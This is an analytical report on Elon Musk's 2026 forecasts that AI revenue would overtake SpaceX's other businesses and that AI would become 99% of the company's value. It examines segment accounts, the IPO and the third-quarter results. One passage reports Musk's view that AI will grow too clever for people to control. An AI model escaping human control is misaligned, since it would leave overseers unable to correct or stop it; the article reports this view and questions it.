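# Elon Musk's August 2026 forecast that AI will be 99% of SpaceX's value

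## How SpaceX came to own an AI business

On 11 August 2026 SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, published a talk in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave staff two forecasts. He said that AI would make up 99% of the company's value within five years, and that revenue from AI would pass revenue from everything else SpaceX sells as soon as September. September has now passed, but SpaceX reports by the quarter, so its total for July to September is only indirect evidence of whether the second forecast was right.

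When Musk spoke, SpaceX had owned an AI business for about six months. Before that, it sold launches and internet access. Its main rocket is the Falcon 9, whose first stage lands and flies again, and its launch customers include satellite operators, NASA and the US military. Since 2020 it has run Starlink, which provides broadband through satellites in low orbit. Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing its shares.

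SpaceX books no launch revenue when it flies its own satellites, which affects any attempt to divide up the company's value. Falcon rockets flew 165 times in 2025, 43 times for customers and 122 times with SpaceX's own satellites. When SpaceX flies for itself, it adds the cost of the launch to the cost of the satellites and spreads the total over later years in Starlink's accounts. Launch revenue therefore understates how much the rockets are used. SpaceX also expects to reserve a good deal of launch capacity for AI satellites. Those flights would add nothing to launch revenue either, and any revenue from the satellites would count as AI revenue.

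### From Twitter to xAI to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired its AI business through two mergers between companies that Musk already controlled. He bought the social network Twitter in October 2022. In 2023 he renamed it X and founded xAI, a start-up that develops the Grok chatbot. In March 2025 xAI bought X for $33 billion, paid entirely in shares (Fortune, 2026).

That merger took effect on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX acquired xAI. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, or $1.25 trillion together. The News reported that shares in the combined company were expected to be priced at about $527 each, and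 that SpaceX was last valued at $800 billion before the deal.

On those terms, AI, including X, made up a fifth of the combined company's value. That share is the closest available starting point for the 99% forecast, but it is a rough one because no stock market had priced either company and Musk was on both sides of the deal.

Musk's stated reason for the merger was electricity. In a memo on the deal quoted by Scientific American, he argued that progress in AI depends on large data centres on the ground, which need immense amounts of power and cooling. SpaceX could in time put the computers in orbit, on as many as a million satellites. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) was more sceptical, describing xAI as "cash-burning" and the merger as a test of Musk's ability to win over investors with distant promises. Both accounts can be true, and the figures SpaceX published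 four months later confirm that xAI was burning cash.

### Grok, X and Colossus

Grok is a family of AI models, first released in November 2023, that answer questions, write software and generate images. SpaceX needs chips for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time a user asks it for something.

X brought in advertising and subscription income and gave Grok fresh text, at roughly 350 million posts a day. X is still a much larger consumer product than Grok. SpaceX estimates that about 550 million people a month used X or Grok in early 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Only 4.4 million customers paid for X's subscriptions and 1.9 million for Grok's.

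The costly part of the acquisition was Colossus, a group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, with an extension, Colossus II, that reaches into Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX measures their compute, meaning the chips and supporting equipment that train and run AI models, by power draw. A gigawatt of compute is a set of installed chips with a combined rated power draw of a billion watts. The measure excludes cooling and other overheads, and it does not show how heavily the chips are used. SpaceX had 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026. One batch of 110,000 recent Nvidia processors accounted for 220 megawatts of that, so a full gigawatt would take about half a million of them.

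SpaceX emphasizes how fast it built its data centers. The first 100,000 processors at Colossus went into service in 122 days and the first 110,000 at Colossus II in 91, compared with an industry norm of about two years for a 100-megawatt site. The comparison somewhat favors SpaceX, because the norm is for construction on empty land and Colossus went into the shell of an existing factory. The gap is still large, and speed is a good part of what SpaceX can now sell to other AI companies.

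### Three segments, and where the money went

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments. Space covers launches and spacecraft for outside customers, and Connectivity is mostly Starlink. The AI segment, which SpaceX renamed Super Intelligence in its third-quarter accounts, contains Grok, X and the data centres, including capacity that SpaceX rents out. Advertising on X therefore counts as AI revenue, even when it doesn't involve AI. The segment now also includes Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. SpaceX obtained an option in April 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

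Reading the results requires three accounting terms. Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period, before costs. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax, and a negative figure is an operating loss. Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as data centres, chips and satellites. It reduces operating income gradually, as depreciation, over the years the equipment is in use.

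The table shows the prospectus figures in billions of dollars. SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, so the 2025 columns cover today's group of companies, even though SpaceX did not yet own all of them.

| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Operating income, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Revenue, Jan–Mar 2026 | Operating income, Jan–Mar 2026 | Capital spending, Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
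| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 7.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 10.1 |

In 2025 AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue and took 61% of its capital spending. In the first quarter of 2026 AI's share of revenue was still 17%, but its share of capital spending had risen to 76%. SpaceX was spending more than nine dollars on AI equipment for every dollar of AI revenue. As recently as 2023, AI had the lowest capital spending of the three businesses, at under $0.5 billion.

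SpaceX's Space and Connectivity segments together made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025, but the AI segment lost more than that, leaving the group with an operating loss. After interest, tax and other items, the group lost $4.9 billion. Much of the AI segment's cost was depreciation on chips and payments for outside computing, which SpaceX records as research expenses because it used the chips and computing to develop Grok. More depreciation will follow, because little of the $7.7 billion spent in early 2026 had yet been recorded as an expense. SpaceX told prospective investors to expect several years of investment before its new data centres made the segment consistently profitable, even excluding depreciation.

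AI revenue was not growing very fast either. It rose 12.5% in the first quarter from a year earlier, compared with 32% for Connectivity. Subscriptions to X and Grok were up, but advertising fell by $100 million while X rebuilt its advertising system. Non-AI revenue (Space and Connectivity) was $3.9 billion, nearly five times AI's $0.8 billion. These accounts do not include the business of leasing compute to other AI developers, because SpaceX signed its contracts with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, only in May. Based on the accounts alone, it would have seemed far-fetched that AI revenue could overtake non-AI revenue by September. Total revenue jumped to $7.81 billion in the second quarter, as Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported.

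### The share listing of June 2026

SpaceX needed outside money to keep spending at this rate. At the end of March it held $15.9 billion in cash, enough for about four and a half months of capital spending at its recent pace, and owed $29 billion in long-term debt. On 11 June it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $135 each. The sale raised $75 billion, more than double the $29.4 billion that Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026).

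Later reports give $85.7 billion instead. The $75 billion figure is for the original sale before fees, and the $85.7 billion figure is for the enlarged sale after fees and expenses. The sale grew because the banks managing it used an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, as Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) explained. All 638.9 million shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. SpaceX had estimated in its prospectus that it would keep $85.7 billion of that after fees and expenses, or $74.4 billion if the banks did not use their option. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) called the $85.7 billion "gross proceeds", which does not fit the number of shares sold.

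SpaceX listed expanding its AI computing as the first use for the money, followed by launch sites and rockets, then more satellites, with anything left over going to general purposes. It gave no amounts and kept broad discretion to change these plans.

The listing also gave SpaceX a market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth a little under $1.8 trillion. That price was about 28% above the one in the xAI merger, after adjusting for a split in May that turned each share into five. The shares closed their first day at about $161, for a value of $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). By 4 August, a week before SpaceX published the talk, they had fallen to $125.33, or roughly $1.65 trillion based on the number of shares at the listing. If Musk meant market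 value, his 99% is a share of SpaceX's market value in 2031.

Musk held about 82% of the votes after the listing, so he can keep spending on AI even if other shareholders object. He also has a personal stake in the outcome. In March 2026 SpaceX granted him 302 million shares on two conditions. The company's market value must pass a series of thresholds, the highest about $6.6 trillion, and SpaceX must complete data centres beyond the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. That is 100,000 times the capacity SpaceX had installed in Memphis and Southaven that month.

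## What Musk said on 11 August 2026

SpaceX posted the talk, which lasts about 29 minutes, on X a week after its first earnings call as a listed company. Musk told staff he planned to give such a talk every three months, after each earnings call, because the calls are currently when he may discuss these matters in public. That remark appears in Long's (龙, 2026) article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *马斯克：AI收入下月将超越SpaceX全部其他业务，五年后AI占SpaceX价值99%*, which gives a nearly complete Chinese text of the talk.

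Musk discussed AI only in the second half of his remarks. He spent the first 14 minutes on SpaceX's early failures, its reusable rockets, Starlink, and Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is still testing. He then gave the forecast for September. He made the 99% forecast in the closing minutes, which were mostly about Starmind, SpaceX's planned AI satellites, and about building AI computers on the moon. He was describing a distant future at that point, although he gave the forecast a date.

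### The wording of the forecasts

Musk was certain that AI revenue would overtake all other SpaceX revenue, but a little less certain that it would happen in September. "Not probably, definitely," he said, correcting himself in mid-sentence, according to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*. He went on to say in the same sentence that AI revenue would "exceed all other SpaceX revenue probably in September — like, next month", as quoted by Wall (2026) in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*. The Chinese text also puts the certainty first and "about September" after it.

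He also said, this time without hedging, that AI would "significantly exceed all other SpaceX revenue" in the fourth quarter. He didn't say by how much.

In the second quarter, AI brought in $2.56 billion, against $5.25 billion for Connectivity and Space together. The Next Web correctly pointed out that AI revenue would have to more than double even if the other businesses didn't grow. It then suggested that within about six weeks SpaceX would either report AI revenue above $5.25 billion or fail to. But $5.25 billion is a quarterly figure, and for September alone AI needed to beat about a third of it, $1.75 billion, plus any growth in Starlink and the launch business since June. SpaceX later reported revenue of $14.6 billion for the whole third quarter, according to *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026).

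The headline about out-earning "rockets" also uses too low a threshold. The AI segment had already taken in more than the Space segment in the first quarter, before SpaceX signed its deal with Anthropic, but it still had to pass Starlink.

"Probably in four or five years," Musk said in the longer forecast, "AI will be 99% of the value of SpaceX". He then became more certain, saying "I'd say five years for sure". Five years from the day SpaceX published the talk is 11 August 2031. He added that SpaceX's value would by then be "some astronomical number".

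### Value, not revenue

Some reports changed the forecast from SpaceX's value to its revenue. A photo caption in Hong's (2026) Fortune article, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, says AI will become 99% of SpaceX's revenue "in the coming years". The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Claims The Majority of SpaceX Revenue Will Be From AI* likewise attributes to Musk the claim that 99% of revenue will come from AI in four to five years. Other sites republished the Motley Fool article, so many readers may have seen only the revenue version.

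The slip is understandable, because Musk used the word "value" loosely. A little earlier in the talk, he put "the value per watt" of AI computing at $30 to $50, meaning revenue per year. But in the 99% forecast he spoke of "the value of SpaceX" and went straight on to discuss how large it would be, so he almost certainly meant what the company is worth.

A forecast of 99% of revenue would be far harder to meet. At the second quarter's pace, Connectivity and Space had revenue of about $21 billion a year. If they never grew again, AI would need about $2.1 trillion a year to reach 99% of the total. But Musk expects Starlink to grow a great deal. On the earnings call he argued that its next satellites could raise its revenue tenfold even if the price of data fell by 90%. That would put Connectivity at about $170 billion a year, and AI would then need about $17 trillion, more than half of last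 year's US gross domestic product.

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect, so AI's share of that value can be much larger than its share of current revenue. It could also be smaller if investors thought AI revenue would cost too much to earn or would not last.

Anyone could also check a revenue forecast in a few minutes, because SpaceX publishes revenue for each segment every quarter. The stock market values only the company as a whole. Working out AI's share of that value requires a sum-of-the-parts valuation, in which an analyst values each business separately and adds up the results, and competent analysts can reach very different answers.

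### The claims and how to test them

The talk contains six claims about AI that events could confirm or refute, at least in principle.

| Claim | Deadline | Evidence that would settle it | Clear or vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue exceeds all other revenue in September | 30 September 2026 | Revenue by segment for that month; quarterly accounts are indirect evidence | Clear, except for what counts as AI revenue and how much weight "probably" carries |
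| AI revenue "significantly" exceeds all other revenue in the fourth quarter | 31 December 2026 | Segment revenue in the fourth-quarter accounts | "Exceeds" is clear; "significantly" is vague |
| 10 gigawatts of AI compute online | End of 2027 | SpaceX's own figure for installed compute at that date | Fairly clear, but Musk called it an aim |
| $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue a year | None given; 2028 is the first full year after the 10-gigawatt deadline | AI segment revenue for 2028 | Conditional on 10 gigawatts; a judge must choose between a full year's revenue and an annualised figure |
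| Inference moves to space while training stays on the ground | None given | The share of inference that runs on satellites | Vague: no date, no share, and no word on whether it covers SpaceX or the whole industry |
| AI is 99% of SpaceX's value | 11 August 2031 | Sum-of-the-parts valuations | The number and date are clear; the method of valuation is open |

In the two revenue claims, "AI revenue" most naturally means the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which SpaceX publishes. This reading helps Musk because the segment includes advertising on X and, once SpaceX owned it, sales from Cursor. According to Gizmodo, the purchase of Cursor closed on or around 15 August, so its sales count for all of September. A stricter judge could exclude the advertising but would have to estimate how much to subtract.

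Musk's revenue figure of $300 billion to $500 billion is his dollars-per-watt figure multiplied by 10 gigawatts, and it is conditional on SpaceX having that capacity. If SpaceX has only 6 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the revenue claim will be untested rather than wrong. The headline on Wall's article first gave 2027 as the year for the $500 billion, but the site corrected it the same evening because SpaceX only aims to have the capacity by the end of that year.

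Musk's remark about inference in the August talk is too vague to check, but he has been more specific about AI in space on other occasions. In February he predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity into orbit each year than the total then on Earth (Fortune, 2026). He said that would need about 10,000 launches a year, around 60 times SpaceX's total for 2025. That forecast can be checked in early 2031.

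The 99% claim also leaves unclear whether the rockets' value counts as AI. If Starship spends most of its time launching AI satellites, its worth depends on AI, and a judge of the forecast could reasonably add it to AI's share. SpaceX's accounting for launches of its own satellites already leans that way. But The Motley Fool argued that the launch business makes the other two businesses possible and that SpaceX's valuation still depends on its plans in space. On that view, much of the value belongs to Space. Musk did not say how he would divide it, and the choice could decide whether his forecast proves right, because 99% leaves only 1% for everything else.

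### What SpaceX had told investors on 4 August

Most of the numbers in the talk came from the earnings call a week before. In the transcript that SpaceX (2026) published, Musk and the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, set four targets:

- more than 2 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026, up from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June
- compute "closer to 10 gigawatts" than to 5 by the end of 2027
- $100 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026
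- $1 trillion of actual revenue in 2030.

SpaceX could meet the compute target for 2026 by keeping up its second-quarter pace. It added 0.4 gigawatts that quarter, and two more quarters like it would bring the total to 2.2. To reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, SpaceX would then have to add nearly 2 gigawatts a quarter, about five times as fast.

Musk was also more cautious with analysts than with staff. On the call he said only that compute "may" be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5, which would be true of anything above 7.5. A week later, he told staff that the goal was 10 gigawatts. When Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asked how sure he was of permits, chips and turbines, Musk replied that SpaceX was planning projects with 20 gigawatts of power and cooling. He did not expect all of them to finish on time, and thought about 15 gigawatts would be ready. The plan is to have power ready before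 the chips arrive, because chips are the expensive part. He said his understanding with Nvidia was that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percent" of its processors in 2027, but gave no number.

Musk was also more confident about the dollars-per-watt figure with staff than he had been with the analysts. "It's just a guess. Take a guess as a guess," he told the analysts about his estimate of $30 to $50, which was for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. He told staff that the value per watt was "probably going to be" that much, and he applied the figure to all 10 gigawatts, whatever chips they contained.

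Annualised revenue is a month's or quarter's revenue scaled to a full year. Johnsen said the $100 billion was based on expected revenue for December and included Cursor. SpaceX would need to take in about $8.3 billion that month, more than the $7.8 billion it took in during the whole second quarter. Musk said this was "not a question mark" and was what SpaceX would achieve "if we basically did nothing". Johnsen expected all three segments to grow, with the most growth coming from cloud services, the contracts under which SpaceX leases compute to other companies.

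This target nearly implies the fourth-quarter claim. If SpaceX earns $8.3 billion in December, revenue from Connectivity and Space would have to reach 2.4 times its second-quarter pace to equal AI's. An analyst who believed the $100 billion target on 4 August could have worked out that AI would overtake the rest around the end of the year, and Musk added the month on 11 August.

Musk said that SpaceX's internal projections had moved the date for reaching $1 trillion in revenue up from 2031 to 2030, with "a non-zero chance" of 2029. He stressed that he meant a year's actual revenue, not an annualised figure. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*, put the growth required at tenfold, but that starts from the $100 billion rate, which SpaceX had yet to reach. From the second quarter's pace of about $31 billion a year, revenue would have to grow about 32-fold.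 Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, told Gerut that the goal was "ambitious and remains a show-me story" but possible if SpaceX kept accelerating.

If SpaceX reached $1 trillion in revenue in 2030 and 99% of it came from AI, everything else would bring in $10 billion, less than half of what Starlink and launches already do. Musk clearly does not expect that. He told the analysts that people were "really underestimating Starlink" and that it might carry most of the world's internet traffic in less than ten years. A Starlink of that size would be worth a great deal, which would also make it harder for AI to reach 99% of SpaceX's value. He did not try to reconcile the two forecasts on the call or in the talk, beyond saying that the total would be astronomical.

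### Why Musk wants SpaceX to win in AI

Musk also gave staff an argument that was not about money. He said the future was "fundamentally AI and robots" and that digital intelligence would probably exceed biological intelligence more than a trillion times over. According to the Chinese text, he then said people would eventually be unable to control AI because it would be too clever. He compared it to an immensely gifted child, whose parents cannot control it forever but can teach it good values while it is growing up. He concluded that SpaceX therefore had to succeed with AI software as well as hardware, and he called that perhaps the most important thing he had to say that day.

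Musk's reason for thinking SpaceX would be a better parent to AI than its rivals was his employees' character. He described them as "some of the very best humans on Earth", in morality as well as ability, and said that an AI that was "sort of SpaceX's baby" would be a very good one. Even someone who accepts that AI will escape control may doubt this reasoning, because other AI companies also think well of their staff, and Musk offered no way to test whether a model had picked up its makers' virtues.

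His commercial plans are also in tension with the argument. If the world's safety depends on Grok having the right values, Grok has to be among the models people use. Yet the revenue forecasts depend mainly on leasing compute to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, which use it for their own models. SpaceX could meet every revenue target in the talk even if Grok stayed behind its competitors. On 4 August Musk told analysts that perhaps 10% of SpaceX's compute would go to training Grok, with far more used for inference or rented out.

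Days after the talk, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", whereas SpaceX and Tesla dominated their industries, according to Gizmodo's summary of an account in The Information. The Next Web noted that Grok trailed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several major benchmarks.

### Training Grok on SpaceX's own data

Musk said SpaceX would pass on its values by training Grok on "the sum total of all SpaceX information". He told the staff that Grok would "in a way" be trained on them and that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI". He said the AI would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs", which he thought was a good thing.

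Musk had already told investors about the plan on the earnings call, where he gave a different reason for it and did not mention values or parents. He said that Grok 5, due before the end of 2026, would learn from all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, and that this would make it "by far the best engineer".

These justifications call for different data, so it matters to employees which one SpaceX acts on. Test results, design files and flight records could teach a model a good deal about engineering, and few employees would consider them private. But they contain very little about anyone's beliefs. For Grok to inherit employees' beliefs, SpaceX would presumably have to use emails, chat messages or recordings of people at work.

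SpaceX did not say which it meant. Hong found no public explanation of what employee information SpaceX would use or how the company would handle that information. The Next Web and Tech Brew added that SpaceX had not said whether staff could refuse. SpaceX did not reply to questions from Hong or The Next Web and does not appear to have answered them since.

Reporters pressed the point because Meta had tried something similar. In April it began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and screenshots. The recordings were meant to teach AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) how people do their jobs. Meta said that it had safeguards and would not use the data in performance reviews. According to Hong, about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. The Next Web reported that Meta paused it in June, after private conversations and performance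 data became visible across the company.

SpaceX has a use for the same kind of data. On the day it published the talk, it launched Grok Bot, a set of agents that sign into apps and complete multi-step tasks. The Next Web concluded that the revenue target depended on the agents, and that the agents depended on the employees' data. It is plausible that the agents depend on this data, but not that the revenue target depends on the agents, at least for 2026. Johnsen expected most of that year's growth to come from leasing compute, which needs no data from SpaceX's staff.

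Other reports also raised questions about how SpaceX handles data. In July a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceX's programming tool, was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed. The company's AI unit promised to delete everything it had received up to then, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported. In September, Constantin (2026), *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, reported that SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train Grok. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* described a possible problem that Cursor's engineers had discovered while developing Grok Bot, in the weeks before Musk's talk.

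## Did AI revenue overtake the rest in September?

AI revenue almost certainly exceeded the rest of SpaceX's revenue in September. From July to September 2026, the AI segment took in $7.56 billion, compared with $7.02 billion for Connectivity and Space together. Any figure for September alone is an estimate, but AI revenue was rising so fast that it is very unlikely to have led over the whole quarter and trailed in the last month.

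The table compares that quarter with the previous one, in billions of dollars. The second-quarter revenue figures come from Axios, and the third-quarter revenue figures come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Space's third-quarter operating result is the total minus the results of the other two segments.

| Segment | Revenue, Apr–Jun | Revenue, Jul–Sep | Growth | Operating income, Apr–Jun | Operating income, Jul–Sep |
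|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.56 | 7.56 | 195% | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Connectivity | 4.29 | 5.25 | 22% | 1.7 | 2.37 |
| Space | 0.96 | 1.77 | 84% | −0.54 | about 0 |
| Total | 7.81 | 14.58 | 87% | −0.14 | 2.79 |

AI's share of revenue went from 33% to 52% in three months. In the third quarter of 2025 it was about 15%.

AI needed about $7 billion in third-quarter revenue to overtake Connectivity and Space combined. Those two segments brought in $5.25 billion in the second quarter, and both then grew. Connectivity added nearly $1 billion as Starlink went from 12.0 million subscribers to 13.6 million, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Space added another $0.8 billion.

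Connectivity alone took in $5.25 billion in the third quarter, which matches the earlier $5.25 billion figure only by coincidence. Several October headlines, including that of Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*, were about AI passing Starlink. Passing Starlink is an easier test than the one Musk set. AI took in $2.3 billion more than Connectivity, but only $0.54 billion more than Connectivity and Space combined.

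Analysts had expected AI revenue to be about equal to that of the other two segments combined. Their average forecasts just before the results, which Gerut cited, were $6.47 billion for AI, $4.92 billion for Connectivity and $1.46 billion for Space. That would have put AI ahead by about $90 million. All three segments beat their forecasts, AI by the most.

### From the quarter to the month

The reports by Gerut and ABC News on the October results give no revenue for September alone, so the case that AI led that month relies on the quarterly figures. If AI trailed in September, it must have led by more than $0.54 billion over July and August and then fallen behind, even though SpaceX was adding leasing customers and had just taken over Cursor.

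September revenue can be roughly estimated by assuming that revenue rose by the same amount every month, which makes the middle month of each quarter a third of the quarter's total. On that assumption, AI revenue was $0.85 billion in May and $2.52 billion in August. It rose by about $0.56 billion a month, which gives $3.08 billion for September. The same method gives $2.54 billion for Connectivity and Space combined. AI would therefore have led by about $0.54 billion in September, which happens to equal its lead for the whole quarter.

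Revenue does not rise in a straight line, especially when a company leases out data centres in large blocks. But the line fits the one earlier figure available. Extended back to April, it gives AI revenue of $0.30 billion, close to the segment's average of about $0.27 billion a month in the first quarter, before the big leases. September's actual revenue is probably above the line because Cursor joined the segment only in mid-August.

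The estimate is weakest for Space, whose revenue is very uneven. Gerut reported 6% annual growth for the segment, which implies revenue of about $1.67 billion in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 41% of that year's total. This year, Space revenue rose by 84% from the second quarter to the third, while missions for customers rose only from 10 to 12, so the number of launches explains little of the increase. If a large government contract brought in most of its revenue in September, Space's revenue that month could have been well above the quarter's monthly average. But AI would have trailed the other segments only if Space had earned about $1.2 billion of its $1.77 billion for the quarter in September.

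On the same estimate, AI revenue was slightly behind the rest in July and slightly ahead in August, when it was $2.52 billion to $2.34 billion. AI may well have overtaken the rest in the month when Musk was speaking. That would not make his forecast that AI revenue would exceed the rest in September wrong, but it would make it less impressive. By 11 August the quarter was almost half over, and Musk could presumably see July's revenue and the start dates of the leases SpaceX had signed. He could mostly work out September's revenue from that information. His success with a forecast one month ahead is therefore poor evidence about one that runs to 2031.

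### Does advertising on X count?

AI revenue exceeded the rest of SpaceX's revenue by $542 million over the quarter. Advertising on X, which SpaceX includes in AI revenue, brought in $538 million. The filing summarised in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) lists the other $7.022 billion under "solutions and infrastructure", which covers everything from leased data centres to Grok subscriptions.

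So the result for the quarter depends on how advertising revenue is classified. The table shows three ways to classify it, in billions of dollars. The September columns use the straight-line estimate and assume a third of the quarter's advertising revenue came in that month.

| Treatment of X's advertising | AI, Jul–Sep | Other, Jul–Sep | AI's lead | AI, Sep (estimate) | Other, Sep (estimate) | AI's lead |
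|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as AI, as SpaceX does | 7.56 | 7.02 | 0.54 | 3.08 | 2.54 | 0.54 |
| Left out of both sides | 7.02 | 7.02 | about 0 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 0.36 |
| Counted as other revenue | 7.02 | 7.56 | −0.53 | 2.90 | 2.71 | 0.18 |

With the advertising left out, AI is ahead by about $4 million, which is less than the rounding in the published figure for Space. That lead also depends on X's paid subscriptions, which must be part of "solutions and infrastructure" because SpaceX divides AI revenue into only two categories. About 4.4 million people were paying for subscriptions early in the year, and removing a few dollars for each would put AI behind.

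The claim is stronger for September, because AI's lead had grown by then. Even if advertising is counted with the rest, AI revenue is ahead by about $0.18 billion. That margin is too thin to rely on, because it disappears if the estimate of AI's September revenue is 7% too high.

Musk was right if AI revenue means the revenue of the AI segment, which is the most natural reading of his forecast. It is also reasonable to exclude social network advertising, in which case AI revenue did not overtake the rest over the quarter but probably did in September.

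Counting only SpaceX's own AI products would change the answer. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report, says SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out data-centre capacity, and calls this "a business closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's". If "mainly" means more than half, then everything else in the segment, including Grok, Cursor and X, earned less than $3.8 billion, which is barely more than half of what Connectivity and Space earned. But excluding the rental revenue would be an odd way to judge the forecast, since customers rent the chips to run AI.

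### What Cursor added

SpaceX attributed the growth in AI revenue mainly to new cloud services agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, EconoTimes reported. Cursor's share of that growth is unclear, but SpaceX could count Cursor's sales for only about 47 days of the quarter.

Cursor would have needed sales of about $11.5 million a day, or $4.2 billion a year, to account for all of AI's $542 million lead. It would have needed about $6.5 billion a year to account for the estimated lead in September alone.

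The effect on growth is smaller. AI revenue rose by $5 billion from one quarter to the next. If Cursor was selling at a rate of $2 billion a year, it contributed about $0.26 billion, and the segment would have grown 185% without it instead of 195%. At $4 billion a year, growth without Cursor would have been 175%, and AI revenue would still have slightly exceeded that of the other two segments. The acquisition therefore accounts for a small part of the growth, and nearly all the rest came from what SpaceX built or leased.

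Cursor's sales should count when judging whether AI revenue overtook the rest in September, because Cursor makes AI software, SpaceX owned it throughout the month, and Musk knew about the purchase when he made the forecast. They should be left out of an estimate of how fast the existing business was growing, and any projection from third-quarter growth should allow for the one-time increase from the purchase.

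### Starlink still earns most of the profit

AI overtook the rest of SpaceX in revenue but remains far behind in profit. ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) reported that the AI segment had operating income of $431 million in the third quarter, after a loss of $1.26 billion in the second. Connectivity had operating income of $2.37 billion, which was 85% of SpaceX's total, from 36% of its revenue. Operating income was about 45% of revenue in Connectivity and about 6% in AI.

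AI's profit margin looks better when measured on the change since June. Its revenue rose by $5 billion and its operating income by $1.7 billion, so about a third of the additional revenue became profit. Connectivity again did better, at roughly 70%. Even so, a one-third margin would be very good for a business this size, and AI's 6% average margin partly reflects the fixed costs of developing Grok.

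The AI segment's earnings don't yet reflect some of its costs. Its capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter. If SpaceX depreciated that evenly over five years, the expense would be about $0.8 billion a quarter, almost twice what the segment earned in the third quarter. The new equipment should also bring in revenue, so AI profits need not fall. But they depend on SpaceX finding customers for each new block of capacity soon after paying for it.

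Space roughly broke even, compared with the $542 million loss that SiliconANGLE reported for the second quarter. So Connectivity earned nearly all of the group's operating profit outside AI.

Many headlines cited SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion, which is a poor guide to how its three businesses performed. Net profit was $1.6 billion more than operating income, so a good part of it came from something other than running those businesses, such as investment gains or a tax benefit.

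### The fourth quarter

Musk's second claim was that AI revenue would "significantly exceed" all other revenue from October to December. At the start of that quarter, AI revenue was 8% higher than the rest, a lead few people would call significant. If AI revenue had stopped growing at the end of September, Connectivity and Space would have needed only 8% growth to match it, and Connectivity alone had just grown by 22%.

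AI revenue is unlikely to have stopped growing, because the third-quarter total includes July, when AI was almost certainly earning less than in September. At the estimated September rate of $3.08 billion a month, AI would take in about $9.2 billion in the fourth quarter with no new customers. It would also have Cursor for three full months.

If AI revenue and the rest each grew by as many dollars in the fourth quarter as in the third, AI would reach $12.6 billion and the rest $8.8 billion, a lead of 43%. AI would still be ahead by well over 25% if X's advertising were counted as non-AI revenue. Accounting for Cursor would reduce the lead slightly.

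Space revenue may fall in the fourth quarter, which would help AI stay ahead. In 2025 it more than doubled between the second quarter and the third, from about $0.75 billion to $1.67 billion, and it nearly doubled over the same period this year. The first and fourth quarters of 2025 together brought in only about $1.7 billion, so unless first-quarter revenue was close to zero, revenue fell in the fourth. If Space falls back to $1 billion this time and Connectivity grows by another 22%, the two would take in about $7.4 billion, slightly less than AI earned in the third quarter. Two years is a short record, but it suggests that AI could keep its lead without growing.

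SpaceX gave no guidance in its August earnings release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The closest thing to guidance was Johnsen's target of $100 billion in annualised revenue by December.

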